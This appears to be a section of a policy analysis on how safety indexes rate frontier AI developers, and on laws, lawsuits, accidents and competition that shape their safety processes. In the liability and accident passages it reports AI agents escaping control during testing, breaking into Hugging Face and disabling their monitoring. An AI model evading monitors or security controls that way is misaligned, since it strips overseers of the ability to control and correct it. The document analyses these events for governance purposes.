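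Some companies had larger half-yearly gains but lost much of them in the next edition. DeepSeek gained 0.65 in winter 2025 and then lost 0.55, while Z.ai gained 0.50 and then lost about half of it. Both companies are Chinese, and the winter edition gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation and had two new panel members, one based in Beijing. A change in how the panel judged the companies seems more likely than two unrelated firms improving sharply within five months and then getting worse.

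### What moved underneath the averages

Even xAI, whose overall score fell between summer 2025 and summer 2026, improved in risk assessment, where its grade rose from F to D-. Its grade for governance fell from C- to F, and its grade for information sharing fell from C+ to D. Those two drops, of about 1.7 and 1.3 grade points, are enough to lower its overall average by 0.5.

Governance and information sharing are also the domains where a company's willingness to answer questions matters most. xAI returned the Institute's survey in 2025 but not in 2026. The survey has 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, which account for much of the governance grade, and returning it is an indicator under information sharing. The missing survey could therefore explain a large part of the biggest change in the index. xAI may well have become less careful too. Reviewers also cited reports, unrelated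 to the survey, of people using its model Grok to make sexual images of minors.

Google DeepMind's gain may have a similar cause. Most of it came in the winter 2025 edition, which praised the company for completing the survey and sharing details of its whistleblowing policy. Greater openness is an improvement, but the practices it revealed may have already existed.

Anthropic's overall score, by contrast, barely changed, although most of its components did. Its grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ between winter 2025 and summer 2026, as did OpenAI's. This is the domain closest to safety assurance, so the fall at both leaders matters even though their averages held steady. Reviewers complained that no company had run uplift trials with human participants on the flagship models under review, whereas a year earlier the index had credited only Anthropic with running them. They also found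 almost no independent review of companies' own tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. No other company disclosed anything about this timing, so the others may have done no better.

Anthropic made up the loss in other areas. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer accused it of undermining frameworks across the industry by retreating from its pledge to pause. A longer, more detailed framework can evidently earn a better grade even if its central promise is weaker.

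Google DeepMind is an even clearer example of how a rating depends on what the raters value. In September 2025 it replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0. SaferAI lowered several of the company's scores because the new text was vaguer. For example, the names of three internal councils had been replaced with "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute raised the company's grade for safety frameworks from D+ to C+ between the editions before and after the revision, and its 2026 edition praises the company for covering manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. Both reactions are defensible, because the new version was broader but less specific.

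Single facts are often more informative than either score. In summer 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its whistleblowing policy. A year later Anthropic had published one too, and the other seven companies still had not. Anyone can check whether a policy has been published, and the answer doesn't depend on who sat on the panel.

### Documents, survey answers and conduct

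SaferAI bases its scores on documents, and the researchers warn that a score reflects whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could score well on its thresholds even if it set them so high that no dangerous model would reach them.

The Future of Life Institute uses more evidence, including news reports, lawsuits and the results of public safety benchmarks, some of which shows how companies behave. Its survey adds practices that companies haven't published, though the Institute can't verify the answers and has to assume they are true. It also says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, since they rarely disclose this. The overall grade is less relevant to safety assurance because it covers other topics too. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence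 until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models with great care.

These differences explain why rankings conflict. SaferAI puts Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Someone choosing a research partner would probably learn more from the last two ratings, while SaferAI's would be more useful for drafting a complaint about a broken promise.

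Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, with editions in October 2023 and May 2024, measures only transparency. The Future of Life Institute describes it as an empirical baseline for how open developers are about their models. Higher scores would mean that other raters had more information to use, but they wouldn't show that any developer had become safer.

Checking whether companies keep specific promises comes closer to measuring conduct. At Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks. SaferAI names six that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. That promise was easy to check because it only required seeing whether a framework was public. Checking whether a company does what its framework says takes more work but can be just as conclusive. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but in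 July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card (its term for a system card). xAI still scores 75% in SaferAI's study for its commitment to report risks publicly, because the study assumes that companies do what their frameworks say.

Both ratings also go out of date quickly. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the rewritten version 3, though the Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026. The Institute's rating uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, several weeks before the public learned of the Hugging Face breach.

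### Does silence deserve a zero?

A developer with a low score could object that it does far more than it publishes, and that a rating based on documents rewards good writing. Amazon has the highest score for security measures, 74%, after devoting almost three pages to details such as which encryption standards it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI each score 40%, which does not necessarily mean that Amazon protects its models nearly twice as well. A company may also have good reasons to say little, since publishing its defences could help an attacker and a detailed promise could expose it to a lawsuit.

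SaferAI accepts that its scores may underrate such companies. It replies that it chose criteria that developers *should* document publicly, because a framework is meant to let others hold the company to account, including legally, and they can't do that if they can't read its commitments. A company that publishes little may also have either weak or strong practices, and outsiders can't tell which without independent audits.

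The reply justifies SaferAI's giving a zero for a missing commitment when the score measures what a company has publicly committed to. It doesn't justify using the same zero as a measure of conduct. OpenAI scores 0% for how often it promises to evaluate its models, because its framework sets no schedule. Yet OpenAI says it now tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning, so the zero would be a poor estimate of what it does in practice.

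The objection is also weaker for some criteria than for others. A company may have good reason to keep the details of its security system secret, but it is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing that the company has an internal audit department.

### Judging a developer from public evidence

A reader can avoid the worst of these problems with a fairly short procedure.

1. *Choose a few indicators before looking at any company.* Each should matter to the question and be something that evidence could disprove. "Takes safety seriously" fails this test, while "tests its corrections after an incident" passes.
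2. *Grade what the company has written, what it does and what outsiders have verified in separate columns.* A strong promise shouldn't make up for weak conduct.
3. *Record missing evidence as unknown.* Use "no" only if there is reason to think that the answer is no. An unknown then widens the range of possible scores, whereas a zero would lower the score.
4. *Change the weights and see whether the ranking survives.* If it doesn't, the ranking depends mostly on the choice of weights.

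The table below applies the first three steps to OpenAI, using its own announcements, SaferAI's score for internal audit and the outside assessments up to November 2026. Readers might choose different indicators or disagree with some of the grades.

| Indicator | Written | Done | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad result during training can stop the run | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Unknown |
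| A named person or committee can stop a release | Yes | Partly: it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but who decided is unclear | Unknown |
| Staff complete and test corrections after incidents | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Internal audit checks the safety process | No | Unknown | Unknown |

If "yes" counts as 1, "partly" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, OpenAI scores 2.5 out of 4 for what it has written, or about 63%. For what it does, it has 2 points and one unknown, so its score is between 50% and 75%. For what outsiders have verified, its score could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Counting the unknowns as zeros would give 63%, 50% and 0%, which would look more precise but would treat the lack of a published check as if someone had checked and found the claim false. The first assessors' reports could considerably narrow the range for outside verification.

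SaferAI's table illustrates the fourth step well. With equal weights, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, 34% to 33%. Its lead comes from governance, where it scores 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. A reader with no strong view about the value of governance should therefore treat the two companies as tied.

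Other comparisons depend much less on the weights. Anthropic scores higher than G42 in all four dimensions, so it ranks higher under any weighting. OpenAI scores lower than G42 only in governance, and would rank below it overall only if governance made up more than about 81% of the total weight.

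## What pushes developers towards more mature processes?

In 2026, several things that could push a frontier developer towards better processes happened within a few months. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce its AI rules in August. Models also became much more capable. Timing alone therefore isn't enough to show which of these caused a company to change a process. Better evidence is a change whose details match only one cause, such as a deadline copied from a particular law.

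### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's published framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, incident response and risks from internal use. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic but can choose the approach, so a company with very lenient thresholds could still comply. This part of the law mostly pushes companies to the defined stage.

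Other parts require a large developer to keep a process running. It must follow its own framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must let employees who work on severe risks raise concerns anonymously, and update them monthly on its investigation. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

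California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much about every 26 minutes, so the embarrassment of a fine may well matter more than its size. Lawmakers had planned a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, and had planned to make assessments of internal use public.

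The penalty can also encourage companies to promise less, because they write the rules they can be fined for breaking. A company that promises to test every checkpoint and skips two has broken its framework, but one that promises to test "where appropriate" and skips the same two probably hasn't.

The European Union's AI Act depends less on a company's own promises. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which developers must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, beginning with the main pretraining run. This in effect requires the built-in stage. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. METR's example, based mainly on the Code, includes short tests whenever effective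 compute doubles, before another team gets access to the model, and before the model gets new tools. METR chose these points itself, so a developer could choose others.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. But the Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so any effect so far probably comes from what companies expect it to do.

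| Law | Timing | Main duties | Part of maturity it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Defined processes, and some that must operate |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Assess risk throughout a model's life | Built-in testing |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with 72 hours instead of 15 days to report incidents | Defined processes and faster incident handling |
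| Illinois's SB 315 | Audit duty from 2028 | Independent audits | Independent review |

The Illinois duty could make the largest difference, because the other American laws in the table leave most checking to the developers. Its effect depends on whether auditors see raw records or mainly policy documents.

### Did the laws change anything?

Company practice largely shaped SB 53, and much of what the law requires existed before it. Its preamble describes frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

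Companies' support for these laws is consistent with this, since a company has less reason to oppose a law that requires what it already does. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law among the measures the company has supported. However, Lehane also asks for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments, which would go further.

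A law that copies existing practice can still keep developers from retreating from it. A large developer can weaken its framework, but it can no longer abandon it or change it materially without publishing an explanation. The law could also have a bigger effect on companies that had no framework. The best evidence of this would be a company that earned more than $500 million, had published no framework before January 2026, and then began testing its models in a new way, since a new document alone would show much less.

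### How OpenAI turned a policy into a legal document

OpenAI provides the clearest evidence of what the laws added. On 28 May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its voluntary Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. The new document is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it needs under the European Code.

Some of the legal framework's contents clearly come from the laws. The voluntary framework sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of victims, while the legal one uses SB 53's figures and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The legal framework also promises a yearly review and an explanation of material changes within 30 days.

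Manipulation is an even better example of the law bringing a topic back into a developer's framework without adding much of a process for it. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework covered persuasion, but in 2025 the company removed it from the Preparedness Framework's tracked risks and said it would deal with it in other ways. The European Code lists harmful manipulation among its four main risks, so OpenAI's legal framework includes it. But OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for manipulation, although it has three for each of the other main risks.

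OpenAI's lower threshold for harm, 50 deaths instead of thousands, also seems to have had little effect. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons has almost the same wording as the old High threshold. If OpenAI had reassessed which abilities could lead to 50 deaths, one might expect the wording to differ more.

OpenAI left several things outside the legal document or made them optional:

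- Practices that go beyond current law remain in the Preparedness Framework.
- The risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to internal ones, and then for the risk that a model gets round oversight.
- OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help, but doesn't promise to.

The limited coverage of internal models fits poorly with the Commission's view that assessment starts with pretraining. The full document that OpenAI keeps for European purposes may include more than the public summary. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework, which makes sense for a compliance document, but the people who run the tests might have different priorities.

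The division matters because SB 53's penalty for breaking one's own framework may not cover a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The state could still use SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic has made a similar division by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

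One reasonable argument for having two documents is that a separate voluntary policy gives safety staff room to try things. If every ambitious sentence could lead to a fine, lawyers would delete those sentences. But with two documents, anyone who relies on a developer's promise now has to check which one contains it.

### Liability

A company can also improve its processes because it fears being sued. This fear can push it further than a law based on industry practice would, because American courts don't have to accept common practice as good enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo the boat had lost.

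Suppose, with invented numbers, that having a second person check every test environment costs $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The check prevents $5 million of expected damage a year (0.01 × $500 million), more than it costs, so a court could find it unreasonable to omit the check even if no developer did it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards therefore already have some legal force, because they help a court decide what was reasonable. This is plausible, but their argument describes how courts could use AI standards rather than how they have used them.

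California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 will be an important test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, failed to follow its own internal policies, and refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has ruled on these allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

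The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could still rely on SB 53. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. Counting each misled customer as a violation would give a far larger sum. The court orders are likely to matter more, since they could require OpenAI to follow a procedure that it may now change at will.

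OpenAI, which objects to being singled out, told the Associated Press that it would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general's office and share information. Four days earlier, advocacy groups had filed a separate suit, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Like the attorney general's suit, it has not been tested in court.

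California's suit came too late to explain most of OpenAI's reforms. The attorney general announced a formal investigation in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, but OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring in August. The company announced agreements with outside assessors on the day of the suit, but had promised something similar two months earlier. A general fear of lawsuits could still have influenced all these decisions.

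The investigation's most visible result so far is OpenAI's disclosure to the state, reported in the complaint, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had published only six cases with its September disclosure framework. The state also complains that it received little. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's description of a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

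Liability can also make companies more secretive. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had been able to disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state is entitled to use published evidence, but another developer's lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to publish it. Aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who make confidential reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports made to the state from public records requests, but that doesn't stop the state from using them.

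Lawsuits also put the most pressure on developers where there are identifiable victims. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting and alleges that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Such cases may lead developers to improve age checks and reports to the police, but not tests of models' biological knowledge, which matter most before anyone has been hurt.

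### Accidents

The changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach, such as stronger isolation and wider monitoring, closely match what caused it. According to Lehane, OpenAI also wants a law requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly if a model gets past its security controls during testing and gains material access to protected systems, which is almost exactly what happened in the Hugging Face breach.

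The main alternative explanation is that models had become more capable. OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test for Astra before wider internal use, and Astra was approaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks regardless of the accident. Lehane attributes the company's new support for some state bills to the recent jump in capabilities, not to the accident. Capability growth probably explains part of the decision to test Astra, but it explains less well why OpenAI extended monitoring to the kind of work during which its agents had just escaped.

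One company's accident can also lead others to look for accidents of their own. According to the advocacy groups' complaint, press reports after the breach at OpenAI described several companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible cases. If so, the breach led them to search more than they had previously thought necessary, although the complaint doesn't show that all of them improved their processes afterwards.

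Older industries show that an accident can lead to lasting change. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams, including engineers from other plants, to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor grade can embarrass a company's management. It can also cost the company money, because the operators' mutual insurer has taken the grades into account when setting premiums.

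The other accident led to a stricter law. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen concluded that workers had probably started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Cullen recommended that operators produce a safety case for each platform. Regulations in 1992 made this compulsory and required operators to have each case accepted by the safety regulator. The government also took responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that promoted oil production.

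The Hugging Face breach resembles Three Mile Island more than Piper Alpha, because it was alarming but caused no known deaths. Within months, three leading developers began planning a common standards body, much as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. But INPO worked under conditions that frontier developers only partly share.

| Condition | US nuclear operators after 1979 | Frontier developers in 2026 |
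|---|---|---|
| One company's accident threatens the rest | Yes, because another meltdown could have turned the public against every plant | Partly, since others face lawsuits and investigations too |
| Companies can share what they learn cheaply | Mostly, because they sold electricity in separate areas | Only for some information, because they compete directly |
| Reviewers can look inside | Yes, at every plant | Only in pilots with limited access |
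| A regulator can act if peer review fails | Yes, it could close a plant | Partly: Europe has untested powers, while American laws rely largely on companies' own rules |
| The technology is stable enough for common standards | Mostly | Much less so |

The second and fourth conditions seem the hardest to do without. Companies may not admit weaknesses to competitors who could exploit them, and a company that gets a poor grade may ignore it if it has no consequences. A body for AI might partly avoid the first problem by using its own inspectors instead of engineers borrowed from competing companies.

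Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, using incident statistics, expert assessments and case histories, and conclude that industry groups have been key to better safety in both. However, they chose two industries in which such groups did well, so their evidence can't show how often voluntary groups fail elsewhere. Both industries also had powerful regulators, so it is difficult to tell how much the groups achieved by themselves. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they evidently don't expect industry groups to do everything.

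A safety-case law like the one that followed Piper Alpha would not require competitors to trust one another, but it would require a regulator able to reject a safety case. At OpenAI, executives approve the safety documentation for a training run, and the company does not need any American authority to accept it. Passing such a law might also take an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha.

### Other companies, customers, insurers, investors and staff

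Other companies have visibly influenced what developers write and promise. Developers copied the structure of the earliest frameworks, though partly because governments were also asking for frameworks at the Seoul summit. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise of employee-level access for outside evaluators, but its first agreements fell well short of that, so peer pressure may affect promises more than practice.

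Under OpenAI's legal framework, outside experts "may" help assess catastrophic risk, but the company's information security already has ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, in which outsiders check its security controls. Customer demand may explain the difference. Business customers commonly ask suppliers for certificates and audit reports like these before trusting them with data, which probably helped make independent security checks routine. But they were protecting their own data, and few customers have a similar reason to ask how a developer contains a model that isn't on sale.

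Insurers could push developers towards more mature processes by charging careless ones more. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by their governance as a whole, not just by whether they meet the legal minimum. There seems to be no comparable public evidence for frontier AI. Insurers would also struggle to set a fair price, because there are no past claims for the worst accidents and insurers usually can't see developers' records.

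Investors have shown little public sign of demanding better processes. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, with about half linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some investors may have set conditions privately, but companies whose safety processes had serious known faults could still raise a lot of money.

Employees have more specific knowledge than any of these groups, and a company may find its best researchers hard to replace. California's complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". But there is little evidence that staff pressure alone changed a particular procedure. SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the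 bill. An engineer on a product team who noticed a disabled monitor would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Which forces have the best evidence?

The ranking below concerns the strength of the evidence up to late 2026, not how powerful each force could become.

1. *Accidents* come first because OpenAI's changes were specific, followed quickly and included costly pauses. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself, and growing capability explains some of it.
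2. *Law* comes a close second. It has the clearest effects on documents, such as OpenAI's new threshold for harm, but there is little evidence yet that it changed how anyone tests a model.
3. *Other companies* rank third, since the copying of frameworks is easy to see but governments encouraged it.
4. *Liability* has produced at least one important disclosure. The suits are too recent to have done much more, though a court order against OpenAI could quickly move liability to the top.
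5. *Customers* probably improved the protection of data, but the link to safety assurance for severe risks is weak.
6. *Staff, insurers and investors* come last. For staff there is some evidence of pressure but hardly any of its results, and for the other two the case rests mostly on what happened in other industries or on what they would have reason to do.

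## What slows the transition or reverses it?

A developer can also withdraw a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first safety framework, removed that framework's best-known promise. Its reasons included competition and the weakness of current tests, both of which also make it harder for other developers' processes to mature.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original 2023 policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was firmer, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable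 levels".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead promises a delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors:

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
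- *Competitors are careful.* There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

For now, "highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, however capable the models are. An outsider would probably most want a promise in that situation, but Anthropic thinks that is also where pausing alone would do the most harm.

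Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge always had an escape clause. At first this covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others had none, but under the new policy it starts from weaker ones and adds more if others do so or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because companies know little about one another's safeguards, and a company without evidence to justify a change stays where it started.

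Anthropic kept its existing protections, known as ASL-3. But it turned a future standard for protecting against theft by foreign states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would present an "affirmative case" that it had made the risks acceptable.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) says its thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that they are harmless, but those tests don't show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but the uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same. Governments also did less than it had hoped. Some future safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation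 RAND describes its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

The policy emphasises competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME*, as quoted by Futurism, that the company "felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training.

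Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company would benefit from judging a borderline result to be below the threshold. A rule with milder consequences might therefore produce more honest assessments. This is plausible, but any rule with consequences has the same problem, and the usual remedy is to have someone else do the measuring, as with drivers' speed.

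Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments, but he accepts that readers could easily have thought the pledge was binding. On LessWrong, a commenter on the post quotes an earlier explanation of such commitments, which said that "if needed, we will delay". The commenter finds it odd to read this as having an unstated exception for when other companies don't delay.

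Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change, but came to think an honest, weaker policy was better than a strong one Anthropic wouldn't follow. They also name commitments Anthropic could have made regardless of competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop while competitors continued, so competition doesn't explain why they are missing.

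### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". According to Axios, the panel said all four had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Those concerns may have affected how harshly the panel judged the changes, but are much less likely to have affected whether it correctly reported that the commitments changed.

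OpenAI did change its wording. Its 2023 beta framework allowed further development only if the risk grade after safeguards stayed within a set maximum, whereas the April 2025 version requires only "sufficient" safeguards. This replaced a fixed limit on the remaining risk with a judgement about the safeguards, though the old limit also depended on OpenAI's judgement, because OpenAI assigned the grades. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Sam Altman's later defence was that the older frameworks had served their purpose but dealt mainly with finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. That is a good reason to add rules for training, as OpenAI has done, but not to loosen the rules for release.

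There is less evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision was vaguer about who decides, but that doesn't change when the company must pause. In December 2025, METR still found rules for halting both development and deployment in all four companies' frameworks. If the panel is right about these two companies, they either changed their rules in the first half of 2026 or kept them in a softer form that METR's list of elements wouldn't reveal.

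SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that some commitments seem to have weakened "without clear justification". It adds that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons. Anthropic's retreat is so easy to criticise partly because the company publishes such a log.

### Adaptation or weakening?

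Four questions help to tell the two apart:

1. Does the new text allow something that the old one forbade? If not, the rule hasn't become weaker.
2. Has the company learned something since it made the promise?
3. Did it change the rule well before following the rule would have cost it anything?
4. Does something else now do the old rule's job?

The table applies them to five revisions.

| Revision | Allows more? | New knowledge? | Changed early? | Replacement? |
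|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: a full assessment after six months of improvements instead of three | Yes | Yes, by its own account: frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones | Unclear | Partly: more time for better tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025: no persuasion tests before release | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Partly: other measures |
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Yes | Little: mainly an argument about which threats matter | No: ASL-3 took effect the same month | None stated |
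| Anthropic, February 2026: no general pledge to pause | Yes | Partly: tests proved ambiguous | Mostly: before the higher safety levels | Partly: Risk Reports and Roadmaps |
| OpenAI, September 2026: safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning | No | Yes: the Hugging Face breach | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The October 2024 change looks mostly like adaptation, but the May 2025 change looks more like weakening, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard. Anthropic argued that someone who wants help with a weapon is more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. This may be correct, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard.

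The end of Anthropic's pause pledge is a mixed case, because only some of the reasons for it were new. Anthropic had learned that biological tests can remain ambiguous even after a long laboratory trial. But OpenAI and Google were already competitors in 2023, and the pledge's original escape clause shows that Anthropic had considered reckless competitors. To the extent that the change rests on competition, Anthropic judged a known problem differently. The commitment also became weaker, because a Risk Report doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything, though that doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right to weaken it.

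Frequent updates to a safety policy can be sensible in a fast-moving field, but outsiders can't rely much on a rule that may change next month. According to the list of versions on Anthropic's policy page, the company published four versions in the 29 months before version 3.0. It then published five versions in four and a half months, from version 3.0 to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was out by 8 July.

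### Why competition discourages caution

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

Imagine two developers, A and B. Each can be careful, and wait until its safeguards are ready, or fast. They compete for a market worth 10. If both make the same choice, each gets 5, but if only one is fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each fast developer also causes accidents that cost *both* companies 2, through lawsuits and lost public trust. (The numbers are invented.)

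| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A is fast | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B each earn 1 more by being fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose to be fast and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 5 each if neither had been fast.

A rule that penalizes a fast company by more than 1 would solve the problem. With a penalty of 2, being fast would earn 4 instead of 6 against a careful competitor and −1 instead of 1 against a fast one, so being careful would always be better. If a regulator catches only one fast company in ten, the fine must exceed 10 to keep the average penalty above 1.

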